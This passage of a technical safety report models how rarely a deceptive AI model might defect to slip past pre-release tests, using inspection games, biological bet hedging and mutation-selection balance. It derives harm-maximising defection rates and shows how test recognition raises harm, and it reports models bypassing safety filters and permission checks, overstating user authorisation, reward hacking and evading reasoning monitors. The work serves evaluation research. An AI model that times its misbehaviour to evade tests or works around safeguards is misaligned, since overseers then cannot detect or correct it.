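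Imperfect inspections change the result. In a model of arms control that ignores the cost of inspecting, Avenhaus finds that a state will comply if the chance of detection is high enough. In the notation used here, the sensitivity s must be greater than G/(G + L). But if false alarms are possible and harm both sides, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. As long as inspections are sensitive enough to deter, the odds of a violation are

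v/(1 − v) = (false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) / (sensitivity × harm prevented by detection).

False alarms thus replace the inspection cost. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, sensitivity is 90 per cent, and each detection prevents 100 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, the violation rate is about one in 9,000.

An inspector can do better by announcing a strategy in advance and keeping to it. If the inspector in the simple game credibly commits to checking slightly more often than G/(G + L), complying is always the better choice, and the violation rate falls to zero. Avenhaus reaches a similar result for the version with false alarms, where the inspector always verifies and announces how sensitive the procedure will be.

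An AI developer could likewise commit to reviewing a random share of a model's work after release. This would deter only a model that behaved as if it took the announcement into account and had something to lose from detection. For any other model, L has no meaning, though the reviews could still catch defections. The inspection game also poorly describes a single test before release, because it assumes that the violator might be inspected at every opportunity to violate.

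### Opponents in biology

Some organisms do face a danger that responds to them. The parasites that cause African sleeping sickness are coated in a single surface protein, and the host produces antibodies against it. A few parasites switch at random to a different protein, survive the attack and rebuild the infection until the host produces new antibodies. Being rare helps them, because the host's defences mostly target the common form. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that trained away the most frequent kinds of misbehaviour and left the rarest untouched. The comparison is limited, though, because a parasite that switches to the wrong protein dies without causing the others to die.

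Hufton and colleagues model this kind of contest by treating the changing environment as a host's immune response. The host chooses how often to switch between two states to slow the pathogen's growth, and the pathogen chooses how often its cells switch between two types to speed it up. When each type of cell does better in a different state, the host's best strategy is to switch quickly and divide its time so that both types grow equally well on average. This lowers the pathogen's growth rate to about 0.197, compared with 0.5 or 0.325 if the host stayed in one state.

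At that point, the pathogen's switching rates make no difference to its growth. The same reasoning applies in the inspection game, where the inspector checks at a rate that makes violating and complying equally good for the violator. With another set of growth rates, in which one host state harms both types of cell, the host stays in that state permanently and all the pathogen's cells take the hardier form. Random switching is worthwhile only when neither side has a single best move. The work is theoretical and does not show that real hosts and pathogens have reached such a balance.

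Prey animals use randomness more directly. Some moths respond to an approaching bat with erratic loops and dives, which make them harder to intercept than if they always turned the same way. Random defection may similarly leave evaluators with no pattern to look for. However, a moth would gain almost nothing by dodging only once in 10,000 attacks, so the comparison explains why defection might be random but not why it would be rare.

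### The rates each theory predicts

The table applies the formulas to the examples above. In the hedging example, half of all periods are free of inspection and a successful defection turns one copy into ten. The tests have 1,000 episodes, the deployment has a million, and an inspection costs one ten-thousandth of the harm it prevents.

| Theory | Predicted rate of defection | Example | Assumptions |
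|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | (qY − 1)/(Y − 1) | 44% | Defection produces extra copies, inspections come in shared bad periods, and only the copies that defect are lost |
| Passing a test, harm adds up | 1/(m + 1) | 1 in 1,001 | One observed failure stops the release, every later act counts equally, and nobody monitors deployment |
| Passing a test, one act is enough | ln(1 + N/m)/N | 7 in a million | As above, except that only the first act after release counts |
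| Inspection game | k/h | 1 in 10,000 | Each opportunity may bring an inspection, both sides respond to each other, and neither commits in advance |
| Inspection game with a commitment | 0 | 0 | The inspector credibly announces a rate above G/(G + L), and detection is costly to the violator |

A single measured rate could not identify the right theory, because each formula can give almost any value with suitable inputs. Seeing how the rate responds to changed conditions would be more informative. Doubling the size of the test should halve the rate if the defector is maximising harm that adds up across defections, but in the inspection game the rate should fall only if inspections become cheaper or prevent more harm. If the defector is hedging, more frequent periods of inspection should reduce the rate. All these predictions require the rate to adjust to the evaluators' methods, which can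 happen only if the model has some information about those methods or if selection over many generations has adapted the rate to them.

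## Does a model that recognises tests need to act at random?

The worst cases calculated earlier assume that a carrier defects at the same rate in testing and in use. A carrier that could always tell the two apart would not need to act at random, because it could behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards, which biologists would call plasticity. Acting at random becomes useful to it only if it sometimes mistakes a test for real use.

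### Unreliable warnings in biology

Many organisms have some information about what is coming, but not enough to rely on. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models this situation. Its simulated organisms live through a series of periods, some of them stressful. An unprotected organism reproduces quickly in good periods but is likely to die under stress, while a protected one has fewer offspring but survives stress better. A signal at the start of a period tends to mean stress is coming, but some signals are false alarms and some stress comes without a signal.

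Two genes control the response, and both can evolve. One sets the probability that an organism becomes protected after a signal, and the other sets the probability that it becomes protected without one. Arnoldini and colleagues calculated a genotype's growth in each of the four kinds of period (with or without a signal, and with or without stress) and took the geometric mean, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

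If every stressful period came with a signal but some signals were false, the best genotype protected only some of its members after a signal and none without one. If every signal was true but some stress came without a signal, it protected all of its members after a signal and a few without one. With both kinds of error, it protected some but not all of its members, with or without a signal. Simulated populations evolved probabilities of protection close to the best ones.

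A simplified version, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose stress kills every unprotected organism, and a protected one always leaves half as many offspring as an unprotected one in a good period. A lineage with a share x protected grows by a factor of 1 − x/2 in a good period and x/2 in a stressful one. When the chance of stress is r, long-run growth is highest at x = 2r, or at x = 1 if r is above one half. The signal changes r, so the best share has to be worked out separately for periods with and without it. The table shows the results when stress and signals each occur in 10 per cent of periods.

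| Chance of stress after a signal | Chance of stress without one | Best share protected after a signal | Best share protected without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 80% | 13% |
| 91% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row the signal carries no information, so the lineage hedges as it would without a signal. In the last row the signal is perfect, so chance plays no part in what the lineage does. In the second row, a lineage that protected itself only after a signal would die out the first time stress came without one, which happens in 6 per cent of periods. A lineage that always protected all its members would survive but grow at only half speed.

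### What a cue adds to the worst case

For a carrier, a test is the stressful period and good behaviour is the protected state. Let a be the probability that it mistakes a test episode for real use, and b the probability that it correctly recognises real use. Suppose it defects with probability p when it takes an episode for real use, and never otherwise. It then defects at a rate of ap in tests and bp in deployment, so a simulation would need two separate rates. The expected undetected harm is

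H = N·b·p·(1 − ap)^m.

This is largest when ap = 1/(m + 1). The carrier's rate in tests is therefore the same as in the worst case without a cue, but its rate in deployment and the resulting harm are both b/a times as high. If the cue wrongly marks a test as real use with probability 0.1 and rightly marks real use with probability 0.9, the worst-case harm is nine times as high as without a cue. The table gives results for 1,000 test episodes and a million episodes of use.

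| Tests mistaken for real use (a) | Real use recognised (b) | Ratio b/a | Most harmful p | Expected undetected acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 in 500 | 368 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 in 400 | 552 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 in 100 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 1 in 10 | 33,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9,000 | 1 (always) | 814,000 |

In the last row, a is below 1/(m + 1), here one in 1,001, so acting at random gives the carrier no advantage. A carrier that defected every time it believed it was in real use would pass the test about 90 per cent of the time. Defecting less often would improve its odds of passing only slightly and would eliminate most of the harm it could do.

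More testing can make up for a cue, but with a ratio of nine the evaluator needs nine times as many episodes. 1,000 test episodes then limit the harm about as well as 111 that the model could not distinguish from real use. Adding episodes that the model always recognises does not help. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 and cannot tell the other 100 from real use, only those 100 count, and the worst case is about 3,700 acts. Making tests more realistic moves the ratio towards 1, so the same number of episodes limits the harm more tightly.

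If a single act would be a catastrophe, a cue makes little difference when the test is short, because the worst-case chance of a catastrophe is already 99 per cent without one. A cue matters more when testing is extensive. With as many test episodes as episodes of use, the worst-case chance is 25 per cent without a cue and about 70 per cent with a cue that has a ratio of nine.

These calculations treat the cue as a yes or no, but a model may be more confident in some episodes than in others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges this limitation in its own work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model would not need to choose at random, because it might rarely be that confident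 anyway. An evaluator would then need to know how many real episodes look less like a test than almost any test does, which an average measure of recognition doesn't show.

### How well models recognise tests when asked

Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues introduced the first dedicated benchmark. They showed nine advanced models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best result was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model acting as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

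Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 413 test transcripts, 333 real ones and 12 newer models. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, chosen to bring out that model's ability, and used the share of "test" answers as its score. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

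Converting an AUROC into a ratio b/a requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. This report assumes, though the paper does not, that they follow two bell curves of equal width. If a model set its threshold halfway between the two curves, an AUROC of 0.76 would give a ratio of about 2.2, and 0.89 would give about 4.2. If it instead treated an episode as real only when it looked less test-like than 999 in 1,000 tests, the ratios would be about 18 and 88. With this stricter threshold, the model with the higher AUROC would act in only 9 per cent of real episodes, but the worst-case harm would rise from about 1,500 acts to about 32,000.

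Nobody has measured the curves that far out. Even if a model confidently mistook none of the 413 test transcripts for real use, the rule of three would only show that *a* is below about 0.7 per cent. That bound is seven times the threshold at which acting at random stops being useful against a 1,000-episode test.

The models also suspected tests where there were none. When six models judged one another's transcripts, those from real use scored about 0.5 on average. A carrier that held back whenever it had such a suspicion would pass up about half its opportunities. Part of the suspicion depended on which model wrote the transcript rather than on whether it came from a test. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. A model's measured awareness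 therefore depends partly on which model's transcripts the researchers use as examples of real use.

Souly and colleagues show how far realism can reduce the ratio. They took tasks from AISI staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran them in a simulated environment where another model played the user and supplied the results of each command. They then showed the models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. With the same bell curves as before, 62 per cent accuracy gives a ratio of about 1.4.

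The result was less encouraging for scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models tested told these apart from real use more accurately, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be partly unavoidable, since developers probably don't yet use models for many such tasks. If they did, a model would presumably be just as suspicious in real use, so a and b would both fall and the ratio would stay near 1.

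### What models recognise without being asked

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, assuming the models answer honestly. The usual lower bound is how often a model mentions testing without being asked. Averaged over the AISI scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but AISI could not see its reasoning.

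The two bounds can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the share of tests with unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A developer who tracked only these mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

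Other developers' figures have the same uncertainty. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but did not always express it. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an analysis of internal activity in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis suggested that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

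Comparing how often a model mentions testing during tests and in real use is more informative than either rate alone, because the harm depends on the ratio between them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the model Beam. In most of its safety tests, Beam mentioned testing about as often as it did on real prompts. The exception was a test made of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The report adds that a lack of such mentions is not evidence that a model is unaware it is being tested.

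Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The next table shows how often the sign appeared. The last column, calculated for this report, compares each test with WildChat, a collection of real conversations. It assumes that the model took an episode for real use whenever it left out the sign.

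| Material | Answers with the sign | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | about 280 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 2.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.9 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 0.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | |

The model nearly always recognised exam questions, but it marked harmful requests as tests less often than it marked real conversations. If these figures reflect what it recognised, a carrier with the same cues would gain nothing from those cues on the two safety tests. But the figures may understate its recognition. The original Qwen model said HarmBench requests were tests 14 per cent of the time, so the retrained version may have lost some of that ability. WildChat is also an imperfect sample of real use, because some of its users were probably testing the model with jailbreaks.

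The researchers then used the sign to check three families of methods that try to detect recognition from a model's internal activity. None consistently did better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that tests and real use produce distinguishable activity in models of every size it examined. These results don't necessarily conflict, because telling two sets of prompts apart is easier than telling whether a model recognised one particular prompt as a test, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

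### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Recognising a test matters only if a model acts on it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of testing changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. They also cite a study in which inserting or removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers.

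In the AISI study, four models worked as simulated research assistants inside an AI company. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of the flagged runs and judged each of those a false alarm, usually because the model had given reasonable grounds for an imperfect choice. Two of the models often refused the work, but did so openly.

AISI therefore confirmed no sabotage. Souly and colleagues give percentages instead of the number of runs, so a reader can't use the rule of three to turn that zero into an upper bound. Any such bound would apply only to the rate in tests. The bound for real use would be b/a times as high, and these were the scenarios that the models recognised most easily as tests.

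Reports from real use avoid that problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how the model behaved when its use inside the company was monitored. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent (one in 10,000) of monitored completions. At a rate just below that limit, a test of 1,000 episodes would usually contain no case. The monitoring found no overtly malicious acts, deliberate underperformance or long-term evasion of oversight, though the figures cover only what the monitors could detect.

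Other faults are far more common. The start-up Gray Swan measured *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, reports rates across 25 scenarios from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

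A rate of 0.8 per cent is less than one in 25, so Gray Swan presumably ran the scenarios more than once. The figure could come from one failure in 125 runs or ten in 1,250. If it was one in 125, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 per cent.

### No sign of deliberate randomness

None of these reports describes a case that looks like deliberate randomisation. The workarounds in Anthropic's system card had a visible trigger (something was blocking the model), and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and no independent goal. Reward hacking at a rate of 50 or 60 per cent is much too frequent to be an attempt to stay rare enough for a test to miss.

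The absence of reported cases is weak evidence, because investigators would find a case hard to identify. Rerunning a failed task normally exposes a trigger, but a model that recognises tests may behave well in the rerun. Suppose a carrier always sabotages a certain kind of program when it believes the task is real use, and mistakes 1 per cent of reruns for real use. It would behave well in all of 100 reruns 37 per cent of the time, and so would a model that sabotaged the task at random with a probability of 1 per cent. To separate the two explanations, investigators would have to reproduce the original conditions closely enough that the model could not tell the difference, or look for a pattern among failures in real use.

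Even a failure that is truly random might not be deliberate. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2016), in *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map*, point out that biologists don't know whether bet hedging evolved as an adaptation to unpredictable environments or began as a by-product of noisy chemistry inside cells and later proved useful. A rare failure with no trigger could likewise be a by-product of the random sampling that language models use to write their answers.

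Researchers have better evidence about whether models can act rarely and at random than about whether they intend to. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some of the most advanced models can take an action at a very low rate when asked, but that they currently need visible reasoning to do it. Developers who read that reasoning might therefore catch a deliberate random choice that they would miss if they only counted failures.

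That safeguard may be weakening. Of the models Anthropic has tested, it rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable of controlling the content of their own reasoning, and it takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

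## What does repeated testing do to the rate of misbehaviour?

If a test removes individuals that show a trait, but the trait helps those the test misses, selection can favour showing the trait at random, only some of the time, without any planning. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, encountered this while studying evolution in populations of small computer programs.

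### Ofria's digital organisms

The programs run in software called Avida. Each is a string of commands that copies itself, with occasional errors that act as mutations. The researchers feed numbers to these digital organisms, and as a reward, those that process the numbers, for example by adding two together, reproduce faster (Discover, 2005).

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, gives a fuller account. Ofria wanted to know how organisms become robust to harmful mutations when mutations are frequent. Organisms that got better at the rewarded tasks would also replicate faster, which would obscure the effect he was looking for, so he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant alone in a separate environment, and deleted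 it if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. In biological terms, this was plasticity, because the organisms responded to a reliable cue.

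Ofria removed the cue by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. If it passed, its descendants could replicate faster in the normal environment.

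Ofria finally succeeded when, instead of relying on the separate test, he tracked replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment. As the experiment ran, he eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism that acts at random can pass one test by luck, but it can't benefit from faster replication without replicating faster, which Ofria was now measuring. The equivalent for an AI model is monitoring in deployment, which is equally strong only if the misbehaviour affects something the developer measures.

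The story is a researcher's anecdote, without published data on how many organisms acted at random or how often. Lehman and colleagues collected such stories through mailing lists because most had never appeared in print. In the earlier version that Ofria gave to Discover, the organisms stop processing numbers during the test, but that version doesn't mention the random stage. The anecdote makes it plausible that selection can produce random expression, but we can't use it to set a rate in a model.

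### Why half the time?

The "half of the time" in the anecdote is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is roughly the rate that selection would favour. An organism that performs the task with probability p passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and its gain from faster replication is proportional to p. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

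The same reasoning extends to longer tests. Suppose that a carrier must pass m test episodes in each generation, and that showing the trait with probability p multiplies its number of copies by 1 + Bp. B is therefore the number of extra copies, per ordinary copy, that a carrier would gain by showing the trait every time. Relative to an honest model, the carrier's fitness is

W = (1 − p)^m × (1 + Bp).

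Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives B/(1 + Bp) = m/(1 − p), so the best rate is

p* = (B − m) / (B(m + 1)).

With one test episode and a very large B, the best rate approaches one half. If B is no greater than m, the best rate is zero, because a slight increase in p reduces the chance of passing by at least as much as it adds in copies. The table gives examples calculated from these formulas.

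| Test episodes per generation (m) | Extra copies if always shown (B) | Best rate (p*) | Fitness relative to an honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 45% | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.004 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 4.06 |

With 1,000 test episodes, selection favours a rate above zero but below one in 10,000 only if B is between 1,000 and about 1,111. Even in that range, the carrier's advantage is at most about half a per cent per generation. As B grows, the rate that selection favours levels off at one in 1,001, which is also the worst-case rate for harm that adds up after a single test.

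The formula assumes that every generation takes the test. Ofria's system tested only new mutants, so an organism that copied itself without error was not tested again. This would have favoured a higher rate of performing the tasks than the formula suggests.

Occasional tests that affect everyone at once can have a more drastic effect. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events*, simulated birds nesting in reeds, where low nests are safer from predators but floods destroy them. When floods were rare and each bird nested only once or twice in its life, low-nesting birds often displaced high-nesting ones during the long dry intervals. The population then often died out when a flood came. If misbehaviour caused a model to be copied more and developers rarely tested for it, models prone to misbehaviour could crowd out honest ones between tests. A strict test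 would then catch the misbehaving models but leave the developer with few honest ones to replace them.

### Selection and planning

Ofria's organisms gained copies by doing what the test was meant to prevent. Most harmful acts by an AI model, such as sabotaging a program, would bring it no copies. B and the best rate are then both zero, so blind selection would seldom produce rare harmful acts as an adaptation.

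Some kinds of misbehaviour are exceptions because they would have a positive B. One is stealing computing power to run more copies of the model. Another is cheating on a task in a way that raises the model's score, if developers use that score to choose which model to build on. But with 1,000 test episodes B must exceed 1,000, which is a very large advantage for any one kind of misbehaviour.

An agent that plans is different because it can value the harm itself. It could accept some risk of removal for the chance to act after release, even if it left no descendants. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this worry, in which an unfriendly AI behaves well during testing because it realises this will get it released. Muehlhauser presents Ofria's organisms as a real case of such a "treacherous turn", which he defines as when a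 system learns to detect that it is being tested and hides its undesired properties until the test is over.

The first stage of the experiment fits that definition, although the organisms had no realisation like the one Bostrom describes. The random stage doesn't fit it, because the organisms could no longer tell a test from normal life. Neither stage provides evidence that selection would produce harmful acts that don't lead to more copies. The worry about those acts depends on the model having a goal and acting on it.

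### How tests change an existing mix of rates

Selection can still change how common different rates are, even if no carrier benefits from misbehaving. Suppose developers begin with many carriers with different values of p, and put each lineage through T rounds of testing with m episodes per round. They remove every model that fails and build each successor from a survivor, keeping p the same. A lineage with rate p survives all the rounds with probability (1 − p)^(mT).

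If p was at first equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average among survivors is

∫p(1 − p)^(mT) dp / ∫(1 − p)^(mT) dp = 1/(mT + 2),

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. After one round of 1,000 episodes, the surviving carriers misbehave on average once in 1,002 episodes. After ten rounds, the average is one in 10,002. No individual lineage has become more careful. The tests have removed the carriers that misbehave often and left the ones that rarely do.

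The uniform starting point is convenient but unrealistic, because under it, half of all carriers would misbehave in more than half of their episodes. The table therefore also has a column for carriers spread evenly over the five tenfold ranges between one in ten and one in a million. Both columns contain calculated values rather than measurements.

| Rounds of 1,000 episodes | Average rate among survivors, uniform start | Average rate among survivors, even spread over tenfold ranges |
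|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 115 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,002 | 1 in 200,000 |

With the uniform start, only one carrier in 1,001 survives the first round. With the even spread over tenfold ranges, 55 per cent survive the first round and about 16 per cent survive all 100. Repeated testing is very effective at lowering the average rate of misbehaviour but much less effective at removing carriers.

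Repeated testing is very slow to weed out the carriers that misbehave least often. If p is one in 100,000, a carrier passes a round of 1,000 episodes about 99 per cent of the time, so it takes about 69 rounds to halve the odds that a surviving model is a carrier. At one round per new model, a developer that released a model every three months would need about 17 years. If p is one in a million, it would take about 690 rounds.

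These figures assume that each round is independent of the others, which may be too optimistic. In the model in Carja and Plotkin (2017), *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity*, offspring keep their parent's current state with some probability, called phenotypic memory, and otherwise draw a new state at random. In a constant environment, a gene that allowed variable states was more likely to take over the population when this probability was higher.

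Memory would also slow the removal of carriers. Suppose a carrier has a 1 per cent chance in any round of being in a state that the test would expose, and a successor inherits its parent's state 90 per cent of the time. Every surviving parent was in the quiet state, so after the first round only 0.1 per cent of the remaining carriers would fail in each round. Halving the odds would take about 690 rounds, compared with 69 without memory.

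### When new carriers keep appearing

So far, we have only considered how testing removes carriers. But retraining for each new model could also introduce a hidden trait into an honest lineage. Geneticists have long studied the same situation in genes, where mutation keeps adding harmful versions and selection keeps removing them.

Mutation and selection eventually balance. *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, gives an exercise about katydids, insects that are usually green but occasionally bright pink. In the exercise, one katydid in 10,000 is pink because of a single dominant mutation, which arises in one gene copy in 100,000 per generation. Each insect has two copies of the gene, so new mutations turn one katydid in 50,000 pink each generation. Selection must remove one pink katydid in five to keep the share of pink insects constant.

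For AI models, let μ be the chance that the successor of an honest model becomes a carrier. In each round, the tests remove a share of the carriers equal to about mp, as long as mp is small. The number of new carriers matches the number removed when the share of carriers is

x = μ/(mp).

This holds when μ is much smaller than mp, and mp is much smaller than 1. Each carrier that passes commits Np harmful acts on average in a deployment of N episodes. The expected harm per released model is therefore

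x × Np = μN/m.

The rate p cancels out because rarer misbehaviour reduces the harm each carrier does, but lets more carriers build up by exactly the same factor.

The next table shows this for m = 1,000, N = 1,000,000 and an invented μ of one in 10,000. It uses the exact removal rate, 1 − (1 − p)^m, so it also covers values of p where the approximation fails.

| Expression probability | Carriers among released models | Acts per carrier | Expected acts per released model | Chance of at least one act |
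|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

In the last two rows, the tests remove carriers more slowly than new ones appear, so every lineage eventually carries the trait. The expected number of acts still never exceeds μN/m. An evaluator who cares about total harm could therefore estimate it without knowing p, but would need μ, which nobody has measured for a trait of this kind.

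The cancellation does not hold for catastrophes. The last column rises as p falls, until p is so low that most carriers never misbehave during the deployment.

The share of carriers could also approach the balance very slowly, over hundreds of rounds if p is one in 100,000. If 10 per cent of models were carriers at the start, the expected harm after ten rounds would still be about nine times its balance value. For any realistic number of model generations, the initial share of carriers may matter more than μ.

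### Haldane's result

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published the biological version of this cancellation in a 1937 paper, reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990). According to *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*, he showed that when mutation and selection are in balance, a population's loss of fitness depends almost entirely on the mutation rate, and not on how harmful each mutation is. Geneticists call this loss the *mutation load*.

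LibreTexts gives the load for a single gene as about 2μ, where μ is the mutation rate for each of the two copies an individual carries. A mildly harmful version of the gene becomes more common than a severely harmful one, so the total loss is the same but is spread over more individuals. This does not hold for a completely recessive version, which does harm only when an individual has two copies of it.

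Haldane's result concerns fitness, which is what selection acts on. In the AI calculation, the harm happens after selection, and p cancels out only because it determines both the harm and the chance of removal. If a carrier misbehaves nine times as often in deployment as in tests, because it partly recognises the tests, the expected harm is nine times as high. If graders also miss half of the harmful test episodes, the expected harm is 18 times as high, or 1.8 acts per model in the example instead of 0.1.

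Biologists disagree about how widely the load formula applies. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* argues that calculations which ignore the strength of selection are unrealistic for humans and have influenced the field for far too long. People acquire so many new mutations that nobody is free of harmful ones. In many microbes, harmful mutations are so rare that most individuals could have none, and Haldane's theory may be appropriate for them, according to the paper. A population of AI models with one rare hidden trait would be more like the microbes, but if retraining introduced many small faults into every model, the population would be more like humans.

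The measured frequencies of harmful mutations don't always fit the theory of mutation-selection balance either. A 2017 study by Amorim and colleagues, discussed in EvMed Review, examined 417 mutations that cause fatal recessive disorders such as cystic fibrosis. Many were much more common than the theory predicted, and in one class the average excess was 30-fold.

### Genes that only some carriers express

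In many genetic diseases, some people who carry the mutation never become ill. Geneticists call this *incomplete penetrance*. It helps explain how healthy parents can pass on a disease, and why healthy people can have many potentially harmful mutations. Penetrance is the closest genetic equivalent of the expression probability, p, although penetrance usually describes a person's whole life and p describes one episode.

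Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, analyse genes that every member of a population carries but only a fraction express. Selection acts only on the individuals that express the gene, so it is weaker overall, and harmful mutations accumulate while beneficial ones spread less easily. The effect is about the same whether expression varies from place to place or over time.

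The balance formula implies that if carriers of a disease mutation are half as likely to fall ill, selection against the mutation is half as strong and the mutation becomes twice as common. The number of people who fall ill therefore stays the same, through the same cancellation as in μN/m. This inference is not taken from the paper.

Natural selection, like a test, can miss harm that appears late. According to teaching notes from California State University, San Bernardino, symptoms of Huntington's disease start at around age 36, so although the disease is fatal, it does little to reduce the number of children a carrier has. An AI model that misbehaved only after release would likewise pass a test done before release, and repeating that test wouldn't make such models less common.

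The effect is the opposite when a hidden trait is exposed more often. Inbreeding makes an individual more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful recessive gene, which lets selection act on it. Suppose one copy does only 1 per cent as much harm as two. By the formula in LibreTexts, if inbreeding gives each individual a 10 per cent chance of inheriting two copies of the same ancestral gene, the harmful version becomes about 11 times rarer in the long run.

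Evaluators could do something similar by choosing test tasks that provoke the misbehaviour. If carriers misbehaved ten times as often in tests as in real use, there would be a tenth as many carriers and a tenth as much harm at balance, without any more test episodes. This would work if the misbehaviour depended on circumstances, but not if a model misbehaved at the same rate on every task.

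## How should a simulation represent the probability of misbehaviour?

The formulas for repeated testing assume a very large population in which all carriers face the same kind of test. A population simulation doesn't need those assumptions, but its programmer has to decide exactly how a carrier misbehaves: in which episodes, with what chance, and with what effect on the number of copies it leaves. Two programs that both set p to one in 1,000 can reach very different results because their programmers made these decisions differently. (Figures below without a named source follow from the stated assumptions, not from simulation runs.)

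### Eicher's simulation of beliefs

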